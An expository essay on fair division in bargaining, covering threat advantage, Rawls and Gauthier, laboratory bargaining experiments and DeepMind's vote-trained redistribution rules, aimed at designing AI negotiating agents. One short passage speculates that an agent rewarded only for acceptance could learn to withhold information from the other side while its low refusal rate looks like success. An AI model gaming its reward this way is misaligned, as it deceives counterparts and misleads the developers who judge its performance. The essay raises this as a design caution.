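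The bargaining procedure also affects the division. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* notes that if one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can claim nearly everything, because rejecting the offer would leave the other side slightly worse off. The bicycle seller could ask for 99.99 dollars. A marketplace that always lets the seller's agent make the final offer is therefore dividing the surplus, whatever rule the agents follow.

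Rubinstein's model is also relevant to the earlier question of whether a rival buyer's low offer for the bicycle should raise the price. In the model, gains are measured from what each party has while they are still bargaining, so a rival's offer only sets a floor under the price. It has no effect if it is below the price they would have agreed on without it.

### Paying for quiet

If Luke and Matthew can pay each other, they can also use a rule called the cooperative-competitive (coco) value. It requires a common unit, so suppose each point in the first table is worth one dollar to either man.

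The rule splits the game into two. In the cooperative half, each man gets half the total payoff, so they share the same goal. The best they can do is to let Matthew play, which gives them 27/2 = 13.50 dollars each. In the competitive half, each man's payoff is half the difference between his original payoff and the other's, so one man's gain is the other's loss. Luke's payoffs in that half are:

| | Matthew silent | Matthew plays |
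|---|---|---|
| Luke silent | 1.50 | −4.50 |
| Luke plays | 7.00 | −1.00 |

Both men do best by playing, so Luke loses $1 and Matthew gains $1. Adding the halves gives Luke $12.50 and Matthew $14.50. To reach this split, Matthew plays every evening and pays Luke $3.50 each time.

The coco value sets this payment by taking into account what each man could do to the other, whereas the summed-payoff rule would leave it open. If silence were the baseline and the men split the surplus equally, Matthew would pay 6 dollars an evening. Under the coco value he pays 2.50 dollars less, because he can make noise.

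Researchers have extended the rule to agents that learn to play multi-step games with side payments. It works for two players who can make binding agreements. Extending it to larger groups is difficult because the axioms that single it out for two players become inconsistent when we add a mild requirement about players who make no difference to the game.

One of those axioms holds that giving a player an extra option never hurts that player, but the extra option may be a way to hurt the other player. Suppose Matthew buys an amplifier that would make things worse for both of them on evenings when both play, with payoffs of −2 for Luke and 1 for Matthew. Even if he never switches it on, he pays 3 dollars instead of 3.50 under the coco value. Under Nash's 1953 scheme, where no money changes hands, Luke loses his two remaining evenings a month. An agent that bargains under either rule therefore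 has a reason to acquire ways of hurting the other side.

### Whether a threat deserves a reward

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to Braithwaite's analysis by imagining that Matthew plays the drums and doesn't care whether Luke is playing. Matthew then loses nothing when both play, so he has no reason to give up an evening. By Braithwaite's method, it would be fair for him to drum whenever he liked. Rawls concluded that the method lacked a morally acceptable starting point.

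His later work generalises the complaint. In a passage quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), Rawls rejects "To persons according to their threat advantage" as a basis for political justice. He holds that fair terms must exclude bargaining advantages that have built up through history and luck. He measures mutual advantage from an equal division, because measuring it from people's current holdings would carry existing injustices forward.

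For the musicians, an equal division means alternate evenings, which are worth 13.50 to Luke and 11 to Matthew. If Luke could sell his evenings, Matthew would buy them all. Splitting the surplus equally would then have Matthew pay an average of 5.75 dollars an evening, well above the 3.50 he pays under the coco value.

But Rawls was writing about the principles that govern a society's main institutions, and he didn't claim that every private sale must ignore who can walk away. Someone can agree with him about constitutions and still think a bicycle seller with a better offer may mention it.

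The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1979 that Braithwaite's solution and its rivals should divide opportunity, not utility. On that view, the two men should share access to quiet evenings, regardless of how much each enjoys them. This is practical for a software agent, which can count evenings but can't see how much Luke hates the trumpet. It also removes Matthew's reason to pretend that noise doesn't bother him.

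David Gauthier took bargaining more seriously than either of them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to derive morality from what rational people would agree to. He defended a division rule that, for two people, coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. But he insisted that bargaining start from a position free of coercion, in which nobody keeps what they gained by making others worse off. He illustrated this with masters who offer to free their slaves in return for continued service. The slaves might accept to escape the whip, but once it is gone they have no reason to keep serving.

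How this applies to Matthew is open to interpretation, but a useful test is whether he would still carry out his threat if the talks were over for good and Luke could no longer be swayed. He wouldn't, because when Luke plays the piano, Matthew gets 4 by listening and 2 by joining in. Playing over Luke helps Matthew only if it makes Luke give way, so by this test the baseline shouldn't be both men playing at once. Without the threat, one man would probably play while the other put up with it. If we have no reason to think either man is more likely to be the one who plays, we can treat this as a coin toss, which gives Luke an expected 13.50 and Matthew 11, the same as alternating evenings.

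The test leaves some advantages in place. It allows Rawls's drummer to keep drumming, since he would do so anyway, and any objection to him has to rest on a view about who is entitled to quiet. It also allows ordinary outside options, so a seller who really would take a rival's offer of 90 dollars is not coercing anyone by refusing 80.

### Will the strong refuse?

Defenders of threat-based rules reply that a rule that ignores bargaining power is useless because the strong won't accept it. They are partly right, since people won't accept a deal that is worse for them than walking away unless somebody forces them to.

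But that only sets a minimum on what the stronger party gets. Matthew gets 11 points an evening from alternating and 2 from a noisy stand-off, so he would lose 9 by refusing to alternate. He might refuse anyway, hoping that Luke will give in first, but Luke can do the same. The reply has more force when the stronger party can go elsewhere. A landlord with twenty applicants can turn down any tenant whose agent insists on an equal split. People can also choose their agents in advance, and few powerful buyers would pick one that gives their advantages away.

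Simulations suggest that populations can settle on fairly equal terms, although they provide little evidence about strong parties who can choose their partners. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, agents claim a third, half or two thirds of a good, and a pair gets nothing if its claims add up to more than the whole. More successful strategies spread. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, 62% of Skyrms's 10,000 runs ended with everyone claiming half. Greedy agents do well against modest ones but get nothing when they meet agents who claim half. However, all agents in the model have the same no-deal payoff, so it doesn't test threat advantage.

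Vanderschraaf studied agents who learn from repeated bargaining, including in the case of the two musicians. The agents could learn many different conventions, but he concludes that equal shares and equal gains are most likely to stand out, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two differ. If gains are measured from the noisy evening, equal gains give Luke 30% of the evenings, compared with 7% under the Nash rule. So a threat advantage need not matter as much among learners as Nash's theory predicts, but Luke still gets much less than half.

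### When the fallback is itself unjust

Matthew's threat is easy to object to because he makes it himself. Often, though, a third party has worsened the weaker party's fallback. Suppose a cleaner's work is worth 30 dollars an hour to a hotel, and an hour of her free time is worth 10 dollars to her. Another employer would have offered her 20, but the other employers in town have illegally agreed not to hire cleaners from each other. Her fallback is therefore 10 instead of 20.

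If the agents split the surplus equally from her actual fallback, her wage is 20 dollars an hour. Without the illegal agreement, it would have been 25. The hotel gains the 5 dollars she loses, even if it had no part in the agreement and both agents bargain in good faith.

Treating outside offers only as floors would remove this loss. The agents would split the difference between 30 and 10 even if she had an offer of 20 from elsewhere, so she would get 20 with or without the illegal agreement. This protects her against losing an outside offer only by making the offer worth less. It would also stop a wealthy principal from using every alternative to get a better price, so people with few alternatives would probably gain more than they lost.

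Her agent could instead bargain as though her fallback were the 20 dollars she should have had, and propose a wage of 25. The hotel could accept, since it would still gain 5 dollars an hour, but it won't if it can hire someone else at 20. Holding out would then hurt her, because she would end up with free time worth 10 dollars instead of a wage of 20. An agent therefore needs two baselines, a fair one for deciding what to propose and the actual one for deciding when to accept.

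The corrected baseline also requires someone to decide what would have happened in a fairer world. A court ruling against the employers would be good evidence. The effect of low pay throughout an industry, or of a childhood in a poor district, is much harder to quantify, and every principal would have a reason to claim a grievance. A cautious designer could have agents disregard threats that fail the test above, correct for wrongs that a court or regulator has established, and otherwise use people's actual fallbacks. This would leave many unfair starting points in place. The cleaner would get her 25 dollars only if she could prove the illegal agreement and if the hotel couldn't easily replace her.

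## What people agree to in laboratory bargaining

Whether a hotel would sign a fairer contract with a cleaner is partly a question of fact, and economists have studied similar questions for decades by paying people to bargain over small sums. In a laboratory, they can set what each person gets without a deal, cap one side's share, or hide one side's payoff, then record which deals people make and which they refuse.

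### A dollar, a cap and sixty chips

In 1974, Nydegger and Owen seated pairs of students across a table from each other and offered them money if they could agree how to divide it. Ten pairs divided a dollar. Another ten also divided a dollar, but one player could take no more than 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other.

All thirty pairs divided the money equally, at 50 cents each. The 60-cent cap on one player's share resembles the earlier price cap on the bicycle. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, that player's share should have fallen to 37.5 cents, while under the Nash rule the cap changes nothing. The equal splits fit independence of irrelevant alternatives.

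The violations of scale invariance mentioned earlier occurred when players divided chips that were worth more to one of them. Both rules give each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 cents to the other. Every pair instead gave 20 chips to the player whose chips were worth more and 40 to the other, so each earned 40 cents. Their total of 80 cents was 10 cents less than an even split of the chips would have produced, and 40 cents less than the largest possible total, which leaves one player with nothing.

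Such perfect agreement is rare in experiments on people, and the setting may explain it. The players sat face to face, both knew what the chips were worth to the other, and asking a stranger for the larger share can be uncomfortable. When later researchers put players at separate computer terminals, the results varied much more.

### Knowing the other player's prize

A defender of Nash could also object that the students were dividing money, whereas his axioms are about utility. Roth and Malouf dealt with this in a 1979 experiment, which they describe in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982). Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. A player could win only the prize or nothing, so caution about money made no difference, and 60 tickets were worth exactly 60% of the prize in utility. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky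 rules then give each player 50 tickets, whatever the size of the two prizes.

In one game, one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. Players who knew only their own prize split the tickets almost evenly. Among the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other on average. A gap of 50 would have given both players the same expected winnings.

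Bargainers seem to equalise whatever both can see. In a later experiment, Roth and Malouf let one player take up to 150 chips and the other up to 75, and told each player only what their own chips were worth. The Nash rule gives the first player 75 chips and the second 37.5, but most pairs settled on 50 each. When players also knew that the other's chips had a different cash value, most deals moved towards equal cash payoffs.

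Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested which player's knowledge of the prizes affected the agreement. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a 1 percent chance of winning their own prize, which was 20 dollars for one player and 5 for the other. Roth (1986) reports in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that deals clustered around 50 tickets each when the 5-dollar player didn't know the other's prize. When that player did know, a second cluster appeared at 80 tickets for the 5-dollar player and 20 for the other, which gives each an expected 4 dollars. The pair's expected total is 8 dollars under that deal and 12.50 under an even split of the tickets.

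The researchers also varied whether the players could be sure what the other knew. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* list how often the talks failed:

| Who knows both prizes | Players know who knows what | Players can't be sure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 8% |
| Only the 20-dollar player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the 5-dollar player | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 17% | 26% |

Talks failed most often when only the 5-dollar player knew both prizes and couldn't tell whether the 20-dollar player knew them too. The 20-dollar player then honestly doubted that the other prize was so small, and the 5-dollar player could easily mistake the doubt for a bluff. In the right-hand column, 5-dollar players who knew both prizes won better terms but lost about as much through failed talks, so their average winnings didn't change.

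### Offers that people refuse

In the ultimatum game, one person makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer on how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A purely selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004), a meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders refused 16% of offers.

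The figures vary more outside the usual student samples. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies for *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, who almost never refused, to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Some people in Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation beyond the family.

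A generous offer can come from a sense of fairness, fear of refusal or a failure to think ahead. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues studied a three-round game in which an equal split was $2.50 and selfish players who reasoned perfectly would offer $1.25. The average offer was $2.11. The researchers tracked which figures people looked up on the screen and found that most didn't work backwards from the last round. People offered only slightly less to a computer, which has no feelings about inequality. When players who had learned to reason backwards met players who hadn't, offers ended up halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. AI agents that plan further ahead than people might therefore offer less.

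Refusals also depend on what each side knows. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* describes sales in which some sellers didn't know how much the buyer valued the good. Buyers who valued the good highly offered these sellers less, as if they valued it little, and the sellers accepted. Sellers were also more willing to tolerate an unfair split if the buyer couldn't have known it was unfair.

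### Equality against a larger total

A fixed sum of money is a poor test of the summed-payoff rule, because every split has the same total. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, gave 112 people in England a direct choice between equality and a larger total. Pairs had two minutes to pick one deal from a list of two or three. They could chat freely, and if they failed to agree they earned nothing. In five of the 22 games, the unequal deals paid 40 points to one player and 120 to the other, in either order, while the equal deal became steadily worse:

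| Equal deal | Chose equal | Chose unequal | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 each | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| 70 each | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 60 each | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| 50 each | 46% | 43% | 11% |
| 40 each | 4% | 85% | 11% |

If points are utilities, the Nash rule switches from the equal deal to an unequal one between the second and third rows, because 60 × 60 is less than 40 × 120. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the equal deal in the first four rows. Neither rule predicts the gradual decline in equal deals, which looks more like the result of people differing in how much they would give up for equality.

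Ten of the games offered an equal deal that had a smaller total than the alternatives but wasn't worse for both players. Pairs chose it 59% of the time, and less often when the favoured player had more to gain from an unequal deal. When the equal deal gave each player 50 and the unequal deals gave one player 40, 71% of pairs chose equality if the other player would get 70, but only 36% did if the other would get 240. More pairs also failed to agree when the higher payoff was 240, as each player held out for it.

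When both players could do better under an unequal deal, fewer than one pair in ten chose the equal one. Roth and Malouf found something similar in a game where one player could receive at most 60 lottery tickets and the other at most 30. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60 and 30, and one chose 30 each. The strict equal-gains rule would give each player 30, so most people seem to prefer the amended version, which lets one player have more if the other gets no less.

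Many of the pairs in England got the larger total and still treated both players equally by playing rock-paper-scissors in the chat for the larger share of an unequal deal. The loser almost always honoured the result, although nothing forced them to. With 40 and 120 points at stake, each player has an expected 80 points, compared with 50 from the equal deal. The game works as a fair coin toss, which Harsanyi's premises treat as no better than handing one person the prize. Pairs almost never played for the larger share when the list included only one unequal deal.

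The same experiment counts against independence of irrelevant alternatives. When pairs could choose between 50 each and a single unequal deal of 40 and 120, 32% chose equality. When the list also contained the reverse deal, 46% did. Averaged over all the games, the effect was modest, with 40% of pairs choosing equality when there were two unequal deals and 35% when there was one. Nydegger and Owen had foreseen this effect with an example of two diners who must order the same dish. The first prefers steak to roast beef, and the second prefers roast beef to steak. If the menu also offers shrimp, which the first likes least and the second likes most, roast beef becomes the obvious compromise.

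### When one side can walk away

Fallbacks also affect people's agreements less than the bargaining rules predict. When two people divide a sum of money and one person's fallback rises by a dollar, the Nash and equal-gains rules both raise that person's share by 50 cents. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found that people responded only about half as strongly as predicted. Models of selfish players couldn't explain this, even with risk aversion, but a simple model in which people also care about each other's payoffs could.

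Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, had 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo run imaginary chicken farms. In each round, two farmers had five minutes to divide 150 hens, whose eggs earned them real money. The researchers varied how many eggs the hens laid, how heavily each farm was taxed and how many hens each farmer would get without a deal.

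In one round, every hen laid one egg, and the fallbacks were 90 hens and 30. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules all split the surplus of 30 hens evenly, which gives the farmers 105 and 45. An equal division gives them 75 each, which is less than the stronger farmer's fallback. A compromise called deal-me-out divides everything equally unless one farmer would do better with no deal. That farmer then gets exactly their fallback and the other gets the rest, so the division here is 90 and 60. Deal-me-out treats an outside option as a minimum, much as Rubinstein's model treats a rival's offer for the bicycle.

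| Rule | Deals that matched it | Average distance from actual deals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 46% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 28% | 17.3 |
| Equal gains | 24% | 15.2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 13% | 17.3 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the rules often predict the same split. Equal money was the most common deal, but the other deals were often far from equal, so deal-me-out's predictions were the closest on average.

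In 15% of all deals, someone accepted less than they would have earned without a deal, which the theorists had assumed nobody would do. In one very unequal round, this happened in more than half of the deals. Without a deal, one farmer in that round would earn 180 and the other 30. An equal division gave them 100 each, which also reduced their combined earnings from 210 to 200.

Stronger farmers agreed to equal splits less often when they had to give up more. When an equal split meant giving up 17% of the fallback payoff, 32% of deals were equal. That share fell to about 19% when they had to give up 44%, and to zero when they had to give up 62%.

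The weaker side often refused too. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the farmer with the smaller fallback wouldn't accept less money than the other farmer, even when the first offer was better than no deal. An agent representing the stronger side can't assume the other person will accept a small gain.

Navarro and Veszteg also tested individual axioms. Scale invariance failed again, because people with more productive hens accepted fewer of them. Pareto optimality held in 99% of deals, and symmetry and individual monotonicity largely held. So did independence, which conflicts with the result from England. Independence may hold when an equal split is the obvious choice anyway, but fail when a deal appeals to people mainly because it lies between two others. Deals met the coin-toss benchmark less often, although the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules always meet it. In one round, two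 thirds of the deals gave one farmer less than half of the most she could hope to get.

### The case for copying human deals

A developer could train agents to propose the deals that people actually make, rather than deals derived from the axioms. The best reason is that a refused offer helps nobody. Suppose an agent can make one offer to divide 100 dollars. If it offers 20 and half of all people refuse, it keeps 40 on average. If it offers 40 and a tenth refuse, it keeps 54 on average, and the other side also gets more. Even a selfish developer would therefore want to know how people respond to low offers.

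The experiments also give some evidence about what people think is fair. The farmers who accepted 100 when they could have had 180 gave up real money, which is more convincing than a survey answer. Their behaviour also helps settle what scale to use when comparing two people's gains, which the axioms leave open. People who can see each other's earnings mostly compare them in money. If an agent told poker-chip players that 30 cents against 60 was fair because utility has no natural unit, it would probably persuade few of them.

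An agent that imitated people might protect the weaker party in some cases. People respond to fallbacks only about half as strongly as the theory predicts, so the agent would give a strong fallback less weight than the Nash rule does.

### The case against

A deal can be common without being fair. Nydegger and Owen themselves wrote that how people behave in an experiment doesn't undermine the logic of an axiom, and it doesn't establish one either. Scale invariance might still be the right condition for an arbitrator who can't compare two people's gains.

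People's bargaining habits also depend on their past experience. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, imagine someone who has always received 80% of the money because, unknown to him, his opponents were working for the experimenter. Suppose you now bargain with him and you both know his record. If you each write down a demand and both get nothing when the demands are incompatible, asking for more than 20% is very risky. It would be sensible to ask for only 20%, although his record has no bearing on what he deserves.

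Roth and Schoumaker then tested the idea by having players divide lottery tickets, where one player could win 40 dollars and the other 10. According to the slides, players spent 15 rounds against a computer that they believed was a person. The computer got one group used to deals near 20 tickets for the 40-dollar player and 80 for the other, and another group used to 50 each. The players then bargained with members of their own group, who could see their recent results. Roth and Schoumaker concluded that different expectations can sustain themselves and lead to different payoffs, even though the players' prizes and options are the same.

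An agent trained on deals from either group would learn that group's division and predict its members' choices well. Real bargaining records have the same problem on a larger scale. If employers have paid one group of workers badly for years, those workers may have learned to accept low offers. An agent trained on those deals would make them low offers, they would accept again, and the next agent's training data would contain even more low-wage deals.

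Rewarding acceptance also creates a reason to hide information. The player with the 5-dollar prize settled for half the tickets when the other player's prize was secret, and sellers accepted less when they couldn't see what the good was worth to the buyer. An agent trained only to get its offers accepted could learn to withhold this information, and its low refusal rate would look like success.

The experiments also don't supply a single target. When the 5-dollar player knew both prizes, deals clustered at 50–50 and at 80–20. A program that learned the average would propose something like 65–35, which may satisfy neither the people who want equal chances nor those who want equal winnings. Someone still has to choose between the two, because past deals don't show which one agents should be trained to reach.

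Laboratory experiments leave out much of what makes real bargains difficult. Most players were students dividing small sums they had not owned beforehand. A computer assigned the farmers' fallbacks at random, so the stronger farmer had no special claim to the advantage. People might defend a fallback more stubbornly if they had worked or saved for it. Splitting the money equally also ignores how much money the players already have, so we can learn little from these results about whether Rita should leave more of the 100 dollars to Pete.

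A developer can still use the evidence to predict refusals while choosing the fairness rule on other grounds. Suppose the cleaner's agent proposes the fair wage of 25 dollars but has to settle for 22. The developer should record the 3-dollar gap as a concession, so that the next agent doesn't learn that 22 dollars was the fair wage. Experiments in which people vote on a rule provide more direct evidence of what they would endorse, because a vote doesn't depend on what a particular opponent will accept.

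## DeepMind's redistribution experiments: letting people choose the rule

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had players share a common fund under two different rules and then vote on which to use again. One rule came from a neural network that the researchers had trained to win the vote.

### Four players and a common fund

In each round, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into the fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them. One randomly chosen player starts every round with 10 coins. The other three each start with the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the game.

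The group earns most if everyone contributes everything. Whether they do so depends on the rule, so here the rule affects the size of the surplus as well as its division. The researchers took three rules from political philosophy:

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone the same share of the fund.
- The libertarian rule gives each player back their own contribution plus 60%.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins that each player contributed.

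Suppose a rich player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, and three poor players each contribute their 2 coins. The 11 coins in the fund grow to 17.6.

| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each poor player gets back | Rich player ends with | Each poor player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8 | 3.2 | 13 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |

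Contributions fell over the game under the strict egalitarian rule, which returns only 0.4 coins to a player for each coin she contributes, and rose under the libertarian rule, which returns 1.6. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poor players soon learned to contribute more, but the rich player didn't. If the poor players contribute everything, the rich player ends the round with 10 coins if she contributes nothing and 6.4 if she contributes everything. Her full contribution would raise the group's total from 19.6 to 25.6.

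### Training a rule to win votes

Training a network takes far more games than people could play, so the researchers built simulated players from about 4,000 records of pilot games. Each simulated player was a neural network trained to predict how many coins a person would contribute next. It voted according to the ratio of its payouts from the fund to its endowment, which had best predicted how people voted.

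A second network learned to set each player's share of the fund from only the current round's endowments and contributions. The simulated players played ten rounds under this network's rule and ten under the liberal egalitarian rule, then voted. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, with the number of votes it received as the reward. They chose the liberal egalitarian rule as the opponent because it had won a simulated tournament among many blends of the three rules. After testing the trained network on people, they added the new games to their data and repeated the process.

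The human players tried both rules before voting. A rule's chance of being used in a final set of paid rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

| Learned rule's opponent | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| A rule trained on selfish simulated players | 57% |
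| Trained human referees | 62% |

The learned rule's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from games with equal or moderately unequal endowments. In the most unequal games, the learned rule got 47% of the vote, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned 2 pounds per vote. They gave poor players too little credit for contributing most of what they had, and were more reluctant than the network to give the rich player a low payout.

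Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule treats a poor player who contributes 2 coins out of 2 as having contributed as much as a rich player who contributes 10 out of 10. But it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Deep mechanism design* as a mixture of ideas from opposite ends of the political spectrum. The six rules compared so far all ignore who contributed what, but these votes suggest that people care about it a good deal when they produce the surplus together.

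### The player who is outvoted

Training on votes still maximises a sum, but of votes instead of coins. In the simulation, votes depended on players' payouts relative to their endowments, so an extra coin did five times as much to win over a player who started with 2 coins as one who started with 10. With three poor players in each group, giving them everything might seem the easiest way to win.

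The rule trained on selfish simulated players did nearly that, and it failed with real people. The rich player soon stopped contributing, which left even the poor players worse off. So the rich player's protection came from being able to withhold coins, and a minority with nothing to withhold would not have that protection.

When three people divide 100 dollars by majority vote, no division beats every other. An equal split loses by two votes to one against a split of 60, 40 and 0. That split loses to 0, 60 and 40, which loses to 40, 0 and 60, which loses to 60, 40 and 0. The result therefore depends on which proposals people vote on and in what order. This may be less of a problem in the investment game, since the tournament of simulated players did have a single stable winner. Still, beating a few rivals doesn't show that the learned rule would beat every other rule.

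Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They say the problem is less serious for income, since the disadvantaged usually outnumber the advantaged, and they suggest adding protections for minorities, like those in law, to the training target. This seems right, but somebody then has to choose the protections, and choosing them by vote would raise the same problem.

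A different way of counting votes can also help. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) trained simulated voters on elections in Aarau and Toulouse in which residents chose local projects to fund. One method funds the most popular projects first. Another, called equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. With equal shares, every simulated voter in both cities got at least part of what they voted for, while the first method achieved this only in Toulouse.

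### Choosing without knowing your place

The players in the investment game knew whether they were rich or poor when they voted. Rawls proposed that people behind a "veil of ignorance" choose principles for their society without knowing their own position in it, so that they can't favour themselves.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had 2,508 people in the United Kingdom choose a principle for an AI assistant, and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, some much denser than others. The other three players were bots, although most participants believed they were people. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or help the players who started out worst off. Some participants knew their own field when they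 chose, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing it.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time video game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles had only the labels A and B | No significant effect |

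An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often. A ratio of 2.6, for example, would raise a 50% share to 72%. Gabriel and McKee (2023) write in *How can we build human values into AI?* that almost three quarters of people behind the veil chose to help the worst off. They also write that the pattern held in all five versions. In the fifth, however, the difference between the two groups was not significant. That version showed participants the same charts of who would get what, so the wording of the principles seems to matter.

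After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant a random field for another round and asked which principle they would now choose. The most informative answers came from people whose first choice had helped them but would no longer do so. In study 2, these people kept their choice at the following rates:

| First choice | Chose behind the veil | Knew their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst off | 66% | 30% |
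| Largest harvest | 29% | 33% |

People who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off were about twice as likely to keep that choice as people who had known their field. But the extra round was hypothetical, so they gave up nothing by keeping it. In studies 4 and 5, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept their choice.

### Fairness or caution

Someone behind the veil might choose to help the worst off only because they are afraid of getting the worst field themselves. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants about their attitude to risk and why they had made their choice. In study 1, attitudes to risk explained about 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness explained 51%.

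The second figure is weaker evidence because participants explained their choices only after making them. A person who has just told an assistant to help the worst off will naturally call that fair, whatever the original reason. Study 4 also complicates the fairness explanation, since people behind the veil still favoured the worst off when they knew the others were bots. Perhaps they were being cautious, or applying a habit formed with people.

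The veil's effect also seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno et al., 2023). The study used dilemmas about self-driving cars to test two versions of the veil, one based on Rawls and the other on Harsanyi, in which people reason as if they had an equal chance of being each person.

### A longer list of principles

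Weidinger and colleagues call the principle of helping the worst off "prioritarian", but their description also fits the maximin rule. Participants had only two principles to choose from, so they couldn't show whether they wanted maximin or a weaker priority for the worst off.

An earlier experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer offered four principles. Groups of five students discussed them and had to agree unanimously on one, without knowing which income they would later draw. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, reran it with groups of language-model agents:

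| Principle chosen | 34 human groups | 33 AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 |
| Highest average with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 1 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 |

Most human groups wanted to maximize the average once everyone had a guaranteed minimum. Only one group chose maximin, and only one chose to maximize the average with no minimum, which is equivalent to the summed-payoff rule. The preference for the worst off in the harvesting game may therefore partly reflect the short list of options.

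A guaranteed minimum doesn't fully determine how to divide a surplus. If Rita and Pete must each get at least 20 of their 100 dollars, every split from 20–80 to 80–20 meets that requirement and has the same total. Someone also has to set the minimum, and most of the disagreement between a landlord and a tenant could become a disagreement about how high it should be.

The AI groups may be a poor way to run such a procedure, because the models have no income at stake and their choices depended on the setup. When Deck and colleagues used Chinese language models, 14 of 33 groups chose maximin, compared with 4 of 33 for American models. When they described the agents in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. A developer could therefore get a different principle by changing the model.

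### Back to the largest total

In a follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, DeepMind's Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) returned to the sum as a training target. They used a game in which a manager hands out units from a pool of up to 200. Four players decide how much of what they receive to return, and whatever they return grows by 40%. If the pool runs out, the game ends.

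The researchers trained a network to manage the pool to maximize the players' total earnings. In the first test on people, total earnings were about 150% higher than under the best of three simple rules, which was to hand out units in proportion to what each player had last returned. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The network did better by keeping more players active. When players returned nothing, it excluded them only briefly and then brought them back with a generous offer.

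The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitates this by dividing part of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. The fraction divided equally is (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool, so it is about 10% at 180 units and 100% at 200. Players earned more in total under a retrained network than under this rule, but their earnings were less equal. They found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play with it again.

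Players may have liked the simple rule partly because the researchers explained how it worked. Players under the network were told only that the manager wanted everyone to earn as much as possible. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a rule by total earnings alone.

How a group adopts a rule may also affect how much people contribute. *Fairness Views, Equal Sharing, and Contributions in Team Production*, which reports one-shot experiments with a common fund, suggests that people may contribute more if they have a real say in the decision and consider the procedure fair.

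### Who took part, and for how much

The participants in the 2022 investment game were online workers in the United Kingdom and the United States, who earned up to 8 pounds for 20 to 30 minutes. In the harvesting game, the bonus for trees was at most 1.50 pounds. It is easy to be generous with such small sums, and people might be less willing to help the worst off if they needed the money for rent.

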